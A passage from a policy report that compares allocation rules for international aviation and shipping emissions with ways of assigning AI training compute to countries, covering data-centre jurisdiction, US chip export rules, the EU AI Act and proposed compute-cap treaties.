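If traffic from London to New York grows, the British government has to find larger cuts elsewhere, but the budget doesn't change the airline's bill. The airline would pay on the Dubai flight, but no government would have to find larger cuts. The Commission explicitly proposes that the newly covered flights should not yet count in the EU's pledge.

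### How journeys became countable

In 1996, the UNFCCC secretariat marked allocation by journey as less practical, at a time when it would have required governments to exchange fuel data. The EU avoided this exchange by requiring operators to report. Airlines began monitoring their emissions in 2010, and authorities can use Europe's air traffic control records to check which flights took place. A 2015 regulation has required large ships that use EU ports to report their fuel use since 2018. Independent verifiers check both sets of reports, and ships must carry a certificate that inspectors can ask to see.

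The EU can count a ship's emissions on a voyage from China using the ship's own fuel records and the ports where it stopped, without any figures from China. Authorities can compare these records and port stops with fuel delivery receipts and tracking signals.

Using actual fuel records also accounts for speed, which the secretariat had objected that a count based on distance would ignore. If the example ship sails 25 per cent faster and emits about 9,800 tonnes, its owner owes roughly 4,900 allowances instead of 3,150. Returning to the original speed would save the owner more than €130,000.

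Much of the data exists because lawmakers required it, though better technology also helped. The EU chose its rule for flights in 2008, two years before airlines started monitoring. The SBSTA instead improved the data first and left the choice of rule for later.

### Foreign reach, double charges and a patchwork of rules

The 2011 judgment did not end the complaint about extraterritorial reach. More than half of the allowances for the voyage from China cover CO2 that the ship emits outside EU waters. The EU argues that the operator chose to use an EU port, and that a rule confined to territorial waters would miss most of the fuel. That defence is reasonable in law, but it depends on the operator needing the port. A small country that imposed the same charge could lose the traffic, and even the EU set its proposed radius to avoid a dispute with the largest powers.

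Double charging was a flaw in the 2008 rule, which covered both arrivals and departures in full. If Canada had copied it, an airline flying from Paris to Montreal would have owed allowances in both systems for the same flight. If every country covered only departing flights, each flight would count once. The half-share rule for ships would also count each voyage once, since the countries at each end would charge for half of it.

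The overlap with the UN schemes remains. For flights, the Commission would let airlines deduct what they spend on CORSIA. In the Dubai example, $250 of credits would save the airline about three of its 126 allowances. Mondaq's *EU ETS Reforms* notes that operators under both systems would still pay more than operators under CORSIA alone. For ships, the Commission has promised a review within 18 months if the IMO adopts a charge, and a similar deduction could follow.

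ICAO (2026) goes further, arguing that the extension would undermine the only globally harmonised measure for CO2 from international flights. ACI EUROPE, the European airports' association, warns of an "expanding patchwork of regional measures" in its statement *Revised EU ETS aviation proposal heads in the wrong direction* (2026). Some member states agree, and defended the present split between the ETS and CORSIA as a carefully calibrated balance in a paper circulated in the Council of the EU.

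The Commission replies in its *Questions and answers on the EU Emissions Trading System (EU ETS) review* (2026) that the extension depends on a further assessment of CORSIA in 2032. If the scheme proves effective, the ETS will return to roughly its present scope. If not, the Commission may propose to include all departing flights. The SASHA Coalition, which campaigns for cleaner transport fuels, objects in its *EU ETS proposal* that the legal text spells out only the first outcome. It adds that governments have used the promise of CORSIA for over a decade to justify not regulating these emissions fully.

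The history partly supports both sides. ICAO's members agreed on CORSIA within four years of the EU's pause, and the threat of a European charge may have hurried them. But the EU had withdrawn the charge by then, and CORSIA, which EU countries accepted in return, costs an airline about a fortieth as much for the same flight.

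## Which states can claim a data centre or a training run

The EU can charge a shipping company for fuel its ship burned off the coast of Africa because the ship docks in Rotterdam. A government that wants to regulate a training run needs a similar link to it, and one run can have links to many countries. Suppose a Chinese developer pays an Indonesian company to train a model. The Indonesian company rents 2,000 Nvidia H100 chips for 90 days at a data centre in Johor, Malaysia. A Singaporean cloud provider operates the data centre, a Japanese leasing firm owns the chips, and the developer later sells the model in France.

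*AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026), from the research institute Epoch AI, gives the H100's top speed as 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second. If the chips average 40 per cent of that speed, the run uses about 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, just above the EU AI Act's threshold of 10²⁵.

### What each link lets a government do

Most state claims over a training run rest on two principles of international law. Under the territorial principle, a state can regulate conduct that takes place on its territory or has substantial effects there. Under the nationality principle, it can regulate its own citizens and companies even when they act abroad.

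| Link | In the example | What the government could do |
|---|---|---|
| Site of the machines | Malaysia | Inspect the building, cut its power or seize the chips |
| Operator of the data centre | Singapore | Order the company to keep records, report customers or stop the job |
| Developer of the model | China | Require a licence before training, or fine the company |
| Owner of the chips | Japan | Restrict who may lease them and for what |
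| Customer who rents the compute | Indonesia | Require the company to disclose what it ran |
| Market where the model is sold | France, under EU law | Set conditions for the sale, or forbid it |

The host government has the most direct power, but it may know little about what the chips are doing. The operator knows at least who rents them, how many and for how long. *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute* (Richardson, Yi and colleagues, 2025) builds on earlier work that proposed, for this reason, that operators keep records of compute use, check developers' commitments and enforce rules. The government of the market acts last. The EU could keep the finished model out of France, but only after the developer had trained it.

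One country often has several claims to the same data centre or training run. Cloud partners own virtually all the computing capacity that OpenAI and Anthropic use, according to Epoch AI. At the end of 2025, OpenAI used the equivalent of about 1.7 million H100 chips and Anthropic more than a million. Both developers and their main partners, including Microsoft, Amazon and Google, are American, so the United States has a claim through the developer, the operator and the owner wherever the chips are. Epoch AI also estimates that five American companies owned 71 per cent of the AI compute it tracked at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024, though its data don't cover every owner.

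The United States has a link to the Johor run because an American company designed the chips, even though no American cloud provider, owner or developer is involved. *Beyond Training* (2026), a paper on governing AI models in use, cites research by Hawkins and colleagues that distinguishes three levels of control over compute: the territory, the nationality of the cloud provider and the nationality of the chip vendor. The vendor's country can attach conditions to chip exports. Those conditions currently reach very far, since Richardson and colleagues found American-designed chips in every AI project for which they had chip information.

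### Who operates data centres outside the United States

Richardson, a researcher at the think tank RAND, and her colleagues measured how often data centres have foreign operators. They searched 193 countries with an AI search tool, checked the results by hand and recorded 775 existing and planned projects in 123 of them. They left out the United States and stopped collecting data in the third quarter of 2024. Chip counts are public for few projects, so they used investment as a rough measure of compute capacity. The recorded investments total $360 billion.

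| Operator | Projects | Investment | AI projects | AI investment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| American | 18% | 48% | 27% | 56% |
| Chinese, in China or abroad | 8% | 5% | 6% | 0% |
| From the host country | 10% | 11% | 16% | 19% |
| From another country | 12% | 0% | 1% | 0% |
| Not identified | 53% | 36% | 48% | 25% |

American companies operated fewer than a fifth of the projects but nearly half of the investment. The study combines this result with an estimate by Synergy Research Group, a market research firm, that 54 per cent of the world's capacity is in the United States. It concludes that the US government could claim jurisdiction over about 76 per cent of the world's compute:

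**0.54 + (0.46 × 0.48) ≈ 0.76**

The study's main weakness is that it doesn't identify the operators of some projects. If American companies ran all of those projects, their share of foreign investment would be 84 per cent, and the worldwide figure would rise to 93 per cent. Other errors could instead make the 76 per cent figure too high. Some governments underreport their projects, and the missing sites in China are unlikely to have American operators. The researchers also asked the search tool about "sovereign compute projects", which may have favoured state-backed projects over ordinary commercial ones. Synergy's figure is a share of the capacity of very large data centres, while the 48 per cent is a share of money, some of it for unbuilt sites. Richardson and colleagues call the result an initial estimate.

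A legal claim also does not guarantee that a government can stop a computing job abroad. Its ability to do so depends on its power to enforce an order, the company's cooperation and any agreement with the host country.

Later counts also show a strong American presence. ITPro's *So much for data sovereignty* reports on a census of cloud regions, which are clusters of large, connected data centres. The researchers found AI chips in 132 of 225 regions, spread across 33 countries, only 24 of which had chips suitable for training. According to The Decoder's *African and South American countries are almost entirely excluded*, American companies operate 87 such AI hubs worldwide, which would be about two thirds of the 132.

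Some of the newest sites have local owners and foreign users instead. According to SiliconANGLE (2026), HUMAIN, a Saudi state-backed company, had eleven 200-megawatt data centres under construction in July 2026 and an agreement with the American developer xAI. By Epoch AI's figures, an H100 chip needs about 1.45 kilowatts, including its share of the server and other equipment. If all their power went to H100s, the eleven sites could run about 1.5 million, nearly as many as OpenAI used at the end of 2025.

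American cloud companies have responded to worries about foreign control by selling "sovereign" versions of their services. Stanford HAI's *The Commercial Landscape of AI Sovereignty Offerings* finds that these products offer more domestic control over infrastructure and data but often rearrange a country's dependence on foreign suppliers.

### Renting chips in another country

Rented capacity is the most common hard case. Since October 2023, US rules have barred exports of advanced chips to third countries "for an entity" with its headquarters in China. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) explains that the rule did not expressly cover renting. Chinese companies that couldn't lawfully buy the chips therefore appeared free to use them in data centres elsewhere, and Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the largest importers of AI chips.

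Malaysia had 117 data centres in November 2026, with a combined maximum demand of about 23,500 megawatts, according to its trade minister in The Straits Times' *'Sudden chill amid a boom'* (2026). That is enough for about 16 million H100s. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia had sold the equivalent of just over 13 million worldwide by the end of 2025, so much of the Malaysian figure must be capacity not yet in use. The figure also doesn't show how much capacity Chinese developers rent, or how much of that they use for training. Some of the data centres run social media and online shopping services.

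In 2025 OpenAI and its partners announced a one-gigawatt site in Abu Dhabi, which the Emirati company G42 would build and OpenAI and Oracle would operate. The United Arab Emirates would have a strong claim over the machines as the host country and the home of the builder, and the United States would have one as the home of the operators and the chip designer. The plan doesn't settle whether OpenAI will train models there or only run them.

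The host and the foreign government can disagree about such a site, but in November 2026 Malaysia and Singapore, both hosts, largely gave way to the United States. Malaysia's government said that data centres in the country had to follow new American chip rules, according to CNA's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026). On 24 November the United States added the Singaporean company Megaspeed International and six related companies to a trade blacklist, alleging a significant risk that they would divert chips. American and Singaporean authorities are investigating Megaspeed. Malaysia's trade ministry then had data centre operators told not to host or serve any of the seven companies. Singapore's government said it did not condone companies using their ties to the country to get around other countries' laws, as Ang (2026) reports in *Singapore defends status as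 a ‘trusted business hub’*.

Both governments have strong commercial reasons to stay on good terms with Washington. A larger host country might have ordered its data centres to ignore the American rules, leaving operators subject to conflicting laws, as American airlines nearly were in 2012.

### Runs in several countries at once

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) predicts that advances in training methods will allow many data centres to act effectively as one. In an early public demonstration in late 2024, the American company Prime Intellect trained INTELLECT-1, a language model with 10 billion parameters, on 1 trillion tokens, using up to 112 H100s in five countries on three continents. At the usual estimate of 6 FLOP per parameter per token, the run took 6 × 10²² FLOP, about half a per cent of the Johor run.

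Each of the five host countries could regulate the machines on its own territory, and the United States could regulate the developer. Documented examples of training runs split across countries are hard to find at the scale of the largest models, partly because developers rarely publish where they train. Such a run would probably still belong to a single developer, so at least one government would have a claim over all of it.

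Statistics on training compute usually leave out the data centre's location, which avoids the problem. *Dror Poleg's Data Dashboard* charts training compute by the countries associated with each notable model, and splits a model's compute equally if it has several. By this measure, the United States and China account for nearly all of the total. If the Johor model were listed under its developer's country, all its compute would count as Chinese and none as Malaysian.

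### Data embassies, ships and satellites

A data embassy is a data centre, or part of one, that a host country agrees to treat much like a foreign embassy. Estonia signed the first such agreement with Luxembourg in 2017. The servers hold backup copies of Estonian government databases, and Luxembourg's officials may not enter without Estonia's permission. The site is still in Luxembourg, which has promised by treaty not to use some of its powers there. In April 2025, Saudi Arabia proposed a much broader version in a draft law that would let foreign governments or cloud companies run data centres in the kingdom under foreign law.

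Which state can claim a data centre at sea depends on where it is and whether it is a ship or an installation. A coastal state governs its territorial waters, which extend up to 12 nautical miles from shore. It also has exclusive jurisdiction over artificial islands and commercial installations in its exclusive economic zone. A ship on the high seas is under the jurisdiction of its flag state. The known projects are close to land, so they raise few new questions. For example, a port's government could regulate a ship moored in the harbour as a data centre, whatever the ship's flag.

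The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 gives jurisdiction over a satellite to the country that registers it. Satellite owners have less choice of registry than shipowners, because only a launching state can register a satellite. A launching state is a country that launches the satellite, pays for the launch, or provides the territory or launch site. If several countries qualify, they have to agree on which one registers it.

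| Facility | Status | Size | Main claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estonia's data embassy, Luxembourg | In use | Backups of state databases | Estonia, by treaty with Luxembourg |
| Saudi Arabia's "AI hubs" | Draft law in 2025 | Not set | The foreign state, with Saudi consent |
| Microsoft's Project Natick, off Orkney | Test from 2018 to 2020 | 864 servers | United Kingdom |
| Undersea data centre off Shanghai | Construction began in 2025 | 24 MW planned | China |
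| Data centre ship by Mitsui O.S.K. Lines | Planned for 2027 | 20 to 73 MW | Port state and flag state |
| Starcloud-1 satellite | Launched in November 2025 | One H100 | United States |
| Google's Project Suncatcher | Planned for early 2027 | Two test satellites | United States |

The one H100 on Starcloud-1 would need about 160 years at top speed to perform 10²⁵ operations. SpaceX applied in January 2026 to launch up to a million data centre satellites, but an application is poor evidence of how many it will build. The projects at sea are closer to the size such a run needs. The 24-megawatt site off the Chinese coast could power about 16,500 H100s, based on Epoch AI's figure for power per chip. That is eight times as many as the Johor run uses, but the site is plainly under Chinese jurisdiction.

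### Location, headquarters and customer in US export rules

According to Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026), American rules until November 2026 required suppliers to have a licence to send advanced chips to about 40 countries. Suppliers also needed a licence to supply a company anywhere in the world if it or its ultimate parent had its headquarters in Macau or a country under an American arms embargo, such as China.

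A rule that took effect on 19 November added a test based on who uses the chips remotely. BIS (2026), the US Commerce Department's export control agency, says the rule should stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get around the existing restrictions. A supplier now needs a licence if it knows that its chips will go to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that provides companies from the restricted countries with more than 12 million units of "total processing performance". The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) reports TechCrunch's calculation that this equals about 750 H100s.

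The Johor run uses 2,000 chips. Its direct customer is Indonesian, but the rule also covers customers that train models for companies from the restricted countries (Katten, *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips*, 2026). A supplier that knew of the plan would therefore need a licence to ship the chips. If a foreign data centre won't provide enough information about its customers, the agency presumes that the supplier knows of a violation.

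The rule also extends the location test to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. Recipients with American headquarters are exempt in those countries if their suppliers file monthly reports. An American operator gets no such exemption from the test for remote customers, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026). Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) adds that shipments to the United Arab Emirates now need a licence, except between preapproved companies.

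The threshold applies to the combined capacity of "linked data centers", which are separate sites that work as a single pool. American officials can therefore add up capacity in two countries without waiting for the host governments to do it. But the rule counts chips rather than operations, so it can't cap the computation used in a single training run. At 40 per cent of top speed, 750 H100s would reach 10²⁵ FLOP in a little over six months.

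The rule is in force but could still change. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives 19 January 2027 as the deadline for public comments. Data centres that already exceed the threshold in serving companies from the restricted countries have 90 days, until 17 February, to obtain a licence.

The agency may also lack the authority for parts of the rule. WilmerHale points out that the agency had previously advised that export rules don't cover providing computing power as a service, because the provider ships nothing to the user. The agency had also supported the Remote Access Security Act, which would have given it this power, but Congress has not passed it. The agency now argues that its 2023 rule already applied to some rented capacity, for example where a Chinese company uses more than half of a data centre's compute. National Law Review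 mocks this argument, saying that nobody had seen such a rule before.

Even a doubtful rule can influence a foreign operator that needs more American chips. The Singaporean provider in the example may have no offices or assets in the United States, but it could lose access to the next generation of hardware. The EU has similar leverage over a ship that needs its ports. Both kinds of leverage would weaken if companies found a good substitute, which for chips would mean ones made without American technology.

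### The market test in the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act applies to companies that put a general-purpose AI model on the EU market, wherever they are based. The main part of the act's definition of such a model depends on how general the model is and how many tasks it can perform, not on where the developer trained it (quoted in Wang, Selbst and colleagues, 2026, *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation*). The act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP poses a systemic risk. Its provider then has to notify the European Commission, evaluate the model, reduce the risks and report serious incidents.

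These duties took effect in August 2025, and the Commission can fine providers of general-purpose models from August 2026. The maximum fine is 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. In the Johor example, the Chinese developer has duties under the act once it sells the model in France, but the Indonesian company, the data centre operator and the owner of the chips don't.

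Training on European soil matters much less under the act. The act exempts research and development before a model reaches the market, so a company could do the same run in Frankfurt for internal research and have no duties as a provider. The table applies both sets of rules to four runs the same size as the one in Johor.

| Run | American licence for the chips | EU duties as a model provider |
|---|---|---|
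| In Johor for a Chinese developer, sold in France | Yes | Yes |
| In Johor by an American company, sold only in the United States | No, but monthly reports | No |
| In Frankfurt for a Chinese developer, sold only in China | Yes | No |
| In Frankfurt by a German company, internal research only | No | No |

Wang and colleagues recommend that regulators use technical measures such as compute sparingly and weigh the alternatives first. Compute is easy to measure but often a poor guide to harm, which depends on how people use a model. This caution would apply whether the EU counted compute by site or by developer.

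The EU may also start to consider who operates a data centre. *European AI Sovereignty Meets the Silicon Shortage* (International Center for Law & Economics, 2026) reports that in March 2026, 25 heads of European cloud companies asked for ownership and "effective control" tests in the EU's planned law on cloud computing and AI. Under such tests, a data centre near Paris with an American operator might not qualify as European. The companies would benefit from excluding their largest competitors, but Richardson and colleagues' figures show a real difference between location and control.

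### Too many claims, and no duty to count

The usual problem with compute is that too many states can claim it. The Johor run has links to the six countries in the table and to the United States, and American and EU rules both apply to it although the machines are in Malaysia. A data centre on land always has a host state, unlike a ship on the high seas, which burns fuel outside every country's territory. Even data centres at sea or in orbit have a coastal, flag or registry state.

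Overlapping claims matter more under a national compute budget than under a per-run cap. Several governments could order the same company to stop a run that exceeds the cap, and the result would be the same as if only one had. But if each country has a budget, Malaysia, Singapore and China could each count all 1.2 × 10²⁵ operations, and a worldwide sum would then count them three times.

The states that could claim a run could also all decline to count it. A government with jurisdiction over a run may regulate it but doesn't have to record it. The American rules require licences for chips, and the EU's require information about models on its market, but neither adds a run to any country's account. The German company's internal run in Frankfurt falls outside both sets of rules, even though Germany could claim it because the site, the developer and the customer are all there.

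## Assigning a training run to countries by the same eight rules

Suppose a developer in country A trains a model on chips that it rents from a cloud company in country B. The cloud company runs the job at three of its data centres, which perform 0.9 × 10²⁵ FLOP in country C, 0.8 × 10²⁵ in D and 0.7 × 10²⁵ in E, for a total of 2.4 × 10²⁵. It owns the chips through a leasing subsidiary in D.

Suppose also that governments have agreed on an illustrative cap of 10²⁵ FLOP per training run. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) and the draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) both propose a limit of 10²⁴ FLOP.

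### The eight options translated

Each of the eight options for bunker fuels suggests a rule for compute, some only loosely. The translation below is this report's own analysis. Amounts are in units of 10²⁵ FLOP.

| Option for bunker fuels | Counterpart for compute | Who receives the 2.4 |
|---|---|---|
| 1. No allocation | A memo item for compute rented to foreigners | No country's total; C, D and E report their shares separately |
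| 2. In proportion to national emissions | In proportion to each country's other compute | All countries; one with 5% of the world's compute receives 0.12 |
| 3. Country of fuel sale | Country where the data centre buys its electricity | C 0.9, D 0.8, E 0.7 |
| 4. Nationality of the carrier or operator | Nationality of the cloud company | B 2.4 |
| 4. Country of registry | Register in which the owner enters the chips | D 2.4 |
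| 5. Departure or destination of the vessel | No good counterpart | Nobody |
| 6. Departure or destination of passengers or cargo | Market where people use the model | Unknown during training |
| 7. Origin of the passenger or owner of the cargo | Customer who rents the compute | A 2.4 |
| 8. National space | Site of the machines | C 0.9, D 0.8, E 0.7 |

A training run has no good counterpart to a vessel's journey between ports of departure and arrival, because the machines don't travel. Instructions and data cross borders on the way to the chips, but hardly any of the computing happens along the way.

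Assigning a training run to the countries where the model is sold is only loosely comparable to assigning a ship's emissions to the country where its cargo is going. The EU's AI Act already uses a market test to decide which developers have duties, but a developer may sell a model in a hundred countries or keep it for internal use. Sales also come after the run has ended, which is too late to apply a limit for the year in which the run took place.

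Unlike ships, which burn fuel far from where they buy it, data centres use electricity where they buy it, so the fuel-sale rule and the national-space rule give the same result for compute. Governments could instead treat rented chip time as the thing sold and assign the training run by the seller's address, but the cloud company could then choose the country by choosing which subsidiary sends the invoice.

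The national space rule is one of the strongest candidates for assigning a training run, because every data centre on land has a host state. The rule fails for ships on the high seas, which belong to no country.

Chips, unlike ships, have no country of registration. The 2025 draft treaty requires each government to keep a register and update it at least every 90 days, but that register lists the chip clusters within the government's jurisdiction and their locations. If owners could choose where to register their chips, they could use flags of convenience, as shipowners do. The cloud company could move its leasing subsidiary from D to a country with room in its budget, and all 2.4 × 10²⁵ operations would then count toward that country's total, even though no chips had moved.

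### Why a cap has to add up the run first

If C, D and E each compare the computing on their own territory with the cap, they find 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7 × 10²⁵. Each figure is below the cap, so none of them finds a violation, although the whole run is 2.4 times the cap. Under national compute budgets, the whole run is still counted when it is divided this way. The three entries add up to 2.4 × 10²⁵, and each country's share reduces what it has left for the rest of the year.

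A budget only needs the parts to add up, whereas a cap asks whether their sum exceeds a limit. Testing each part against the limit doesn't answer that question. If every host looks only at its own territory, the largest run that can escape notice is:

**largest unnoticed run = number of host countries × cap**

With three host countries, a run could reach 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Scher and Thiergart describe a run on 100,000 H100 chips spread over 20 data centres, with 5,000 chips in each. If each data centre were in a different country, the run could reach 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP, twenty times the cap. Some companies already routinely split runs between buildings. Google, for example, trained its Gemini 1 and 1.5 models across several data centres.

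A per-run cap therefore has to add up the run before assigning it to anyone. Some of the eight rules appear to do this automatically. The operator rule assigns the whole run to B because one company ran all three sites, but it would divide the run if the developer rented from three companies based in three countries. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) compares splitting a run this way to structuring, where criminals split a large payment to stay below the amount that banks must report. The customer rule assigns the whole run to A, unless the developer rents through three front companies.

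For this reason, *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024), a paper on what cloud companies could do for regulators, recommends that they report in a standard form and that someone combine the reports. One way to combine them would be to give every large run a number, which each cloud company would have to quote in its reports.

The two draft treaties apply their caps to the run or the model and deal with location separately. Miotti's draft bans AI systems above the limit and requires each state to report where its large concentrations of hardware are. The 2025 draft forbids each government to let "any entity within its jurisdiction" carry out a run above the limit. Governments would have to report any run above 10²² FLOP before it starts, with an estimate of its total FLOP. The draft also treats chips as one cluster if they are networked to work together, even if they are far apart.

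On that wording, all five countries in the example would probably have a duty to stop the run. The estimate is the weak point, because if the developer tells each host only about the work done there, somebody has to notice that the three jobs are parts of the same run. *The Closing Window* (2026) warns that if developers learn to train dangerous models across clusters that are each small enough to be permitted, a compute threshold will need extra monitoring or restrictions to keep working.

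### What belongs in the sum

Adding up a run also requires agreement on what the run includes. Suppose the three sites worked in sequence. C did the pre-training, in which a model learns from a very large body of data. D had an older model write more training data, and E refined the new model by reinforcement learning, which rewards good answers.

A regulator who counts only pre-training gets 0.9 × 10²⁵ FLOP, so the model falls below the 10²⁵ threshold. A recital of the EU's AI Act suggests counting all the computation meant to improve a model before its release, including generating data and later fine-tuning. Counting this way gives 2.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

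*Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) disagrees with the recital, arguing that including the later stages is impractical and that fine-tuning would add little. The second argument is weaker now that developers spend much more compute on reinforcement learning. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) would instead count all of a project's compute, including repeated calculations and abandoned branches, because developers could otherwise hide large parts of their work. It would accept reasonable estimates, which partly answers the objection that counting the later stages is impractical.

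The unit also needs a definition. Miotti's draft defines a FLOP as an operation on 32-bit numbers, while developers mostly train with shorter, less precise ones. The 2025 draft uses 16-bit operations as its standard. With 8-bit numbers, two operations might reasonably count as one, which would halve the total. The 2025 draft prevents this by using whichever count is higher.

Caps and budgets also need different counts when one model builds on another. Suppose the developer in A releases its model openly, and a company in country F trains it further with 0.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. F's budget should record only that 0.2 × 10²⁵, because other entries already include the original 2.4 × 10²⁵. A cap is meant to limit all the compute that went into a model, which is now 2.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP. *Keep the Future Human* (2023) would count this way, including every computation that could have affected the model's output.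 *Practical Principles* would leave out the compute behind open resources that already existed, so F's model would count as 0.2 × 10²⁵ and comply with the cap. The 2025 draft instead sets a separate limit of 10²³ FLOP for further training, and F's company would use 20 times that amount.

### Control, data, fairness and coverage

The SBSTA's questions about bunker fuels also help in choosing among the rules for compute. The four serious candidates assign a training run by the site, the cloud company's nationality, the chip register or the customer.

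**Control.** C can cut the power to its data centre, but that stops only its own part of the run. The developer could then move the work to D or E if they had chips to spare. Because jobs can move between data centres, a site-based budget has some of the weakness of counting ship fuel where it is sold. Customers would go to hosts with room in their budgets or no budget at all. B can order its cloud company to stop at all three sites, and *Governing Through the Cloud* rates cutting off a customer's account as highly feasible. A can require a licence before the developer starts. The country of the leasing subsidiary has the least control, because a lessor doesn't decide what runs on the chips.

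**Data.** Researchers outside government know much more about who owns chips than about where they are. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, report that Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to an owner, or 78 per cent, but the facilities it has located hold only 15 per cent. This gap supports a rule based on owners less than it seems to, because Epoch AI looked only for large sites it could confirm from public sources, while a host government can also consult building permits, electricity bills and customs records.

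The cloud company has the best figures on compute use. Richardson and colleagues note that both the United States and China have laws requiring their companies to hand over data wherever they store it, so the company's government may be able to demand these figures even from sites abroad. Treaty drafters have paid more attention to locating chips than to measuring their use. Of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare, seven include a registry of chip locations and five include reports of compute use.

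**Fairness.** The customer decided to train the model and expects to profit from it, so the customer rule comes closest to the polluter-pays principle. The site rule assigns the run to countries that may gain little beyond rent and electricity sales. American companies run so many data centres abroad that the operator rule would require the United States to fit a great deal of work for foreign customers into its own budget.

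**Coverage.** The site rule covers every machine on land. The operator rule has a gap if a developer uses its own data centre and claims to have no customer. Regulators can close this gap by treating the company as its own customer, as *Governing Through the Cloud* recommends. Richardson and colleagues couldn't identify an operator for about half of the projects in their data. The customer rule fails when an intermediary rents the chips and conceals who they are for.

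The site rule looks best for national budgets, mainly because it assigns each operation to exactly one country. That country can also inspect the machines. The site rule is less fair than the customer rule, but a later adjustment between governments could correct that.

A per-run cap is better assigned to the developer's country, after the cloud companies' reports have been added up. Only the developer knows the whole plan, and its government can refuse permission before training begins at any site. The host countries and the cloud company's government can be backups, because a cap, unlike a budget, doesn't need a single responsible country.

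### When countries follow different rules

Governments could choose different rules. The table shows what the five countries would record for the example run under two mixtures of rules, in units of 10²⁵ FLOP.

| Country | Rule in the first mixture | Counts | Rule in the second mixture | Counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, developer | Site | 0 | Customer | 2.4 |
| B, cloud company | Site | 0 | Site | 0 |
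| C, host | Site | 0.9 | Site | 0.9 |
| D, host | Customer | 0 | Site | 0.8 |
| E, host | Customer | 0 | Site | 0.7 |
| Total | | 0.9 | | 4.8 |

In the first mixture, 1.5 × 10²⁵ operations are in no country's total, because D and E assign them to A, and A counts only operations run on machines in its own territory. In the second, every operation is counted twice.

Gaps are the more likely result if governments choose freely. A country with many developers and few data centres does better under the site rule, and one with the opposite mix does better under the customer rule. Both methods are defensible, but if each country chose the one that favours it, neither would count the runs that the first country's developers carry out in the second country's data centres.

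Governments made this kind of mistake with traded electricity in their first reports under the climate convention. According to UNFCCC's *Methodological Issues* (1996), Denmark calculated what its own power stations would have emitted if they had generated the electricity it imported in 1990, which changed its CO2 figure by about 12 per cent. The Netherlands included imports in its projection for 2000 but attached no emissions to them. Switzerland left emissions from traded electricity out of its projections. The secretariat warned that such differences could lead to double counting and under-reporting.

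Draft guidelines from UNFCCC (1996) allowed a government to adjust its inventory for electricity trade, but required it to explain the method and publish the figures with and without the adjustment. A compute ledger could go further and record the site, the cloud company and the customer for every large job. Anyone with access could then recalculate the totals under any of the rules, and governments could start collecting data before agreeing on a rule.

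### Rented compute and exported electricity

Inventories count the emissions from traded electricity in the country that generates it, not the one that uses it. The choice between assigning a training run to the data centre's country and assigning it to the customer's is closely similar, because data centres and power stations both stand in one country and send their product to another through a cable. A ship, by contrast, carries its fuel away from the country that supplied it and burns it where no government has a meter.

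In 1996 the UNFCCC noted that counting emissions where power is generated could make it harder for a country that exports fossil-fuel power to meet its own target. A country that hosts data centres would have the same problem. If C had a yearly budget of 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, the developer in A would use up 45 per cent of it with one run. C might respond by charging foreign customers more or turning them away.

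If governments moved the example run to the consumer's account instead, C, D and E would subtract 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7 × 10²⁵, and A would add 2.4 × 10²⁵. The world total wouldn't change as long as the governments agreed on the amounts. The secretariat had no method for trades among more than two countries, and this one involves at least four.

The calculation would be simpler for compute than for electricity in one respect. A cloud company knows which chips ran each customer's work, and an operation in C counts the same as one in D if both sites use the same number format. The emissions from a unit of electricity depend on the power station, and a buyer can't tell which station supplied it once power from different stations mixes in the grid. More than 99 per cent of Norway's electricity came from hydropower, while about 97 per cent of Denmark's generating system was thermal, mostly coal-fired.

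Governments could also avoid part of the problem by sharing a limit. A study of Denmark, Norway and Sweden found that a joint emission goal combined with electricity trade would reduce emissions more cheaply than separate national efforts. If A, C, D and E had a joint compute budget, they could count the run once without dividing it among themselves.

There are other differences between compute and both of the older cases, and some of them make the comparison less reassuring.

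**Metering.** Cloud companies already record which chips a customer rents and for how many hours, because they bill for them, and *Governing Through the Cloud* describes these records as very hard for customers to falsify. But chip-hours give only an upper limit on the computing done, whereas the weight on a ship's fuel receipt gives the CO2 to within about 3 per cent. An H100 can perform up to 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second. If the chips in C averaged 40 per cent of that speed, the bill would show about 6.3 million chip-hours, which could have produced as much as 2.25 × 10²⁵ FLOP, compared with the actual 0.9 × 10²⁵. Some cloud companies also measure how heavily the chips are used, which would narrow the range.

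Even a rough upper limit would give C a reason to ask about the job when C knows nothing about D and E. But it would make any job above 0.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP equally suspect, including many that comply with the cap.

**Secrecy.** A power company has little reason to hide how much electricity crosses a border, but a developer's training compute reveals its strategy to competitors, and governments may treat some runs as military secrets. Cloud companies generally design their systems so that they can't see a customer's code or data, but they can often tell training from other work by its pattern of power use and network traffic. In one set of experiments, software distinguished among ten types of AI model with 95 per cent accuracy, though conditions were tidier than in a commercial data centre and no customers were trying to deceive it. Secrecy therefore weakens the comparison most when enforcing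 a cap requires showing that three jobs at three sites are one run.

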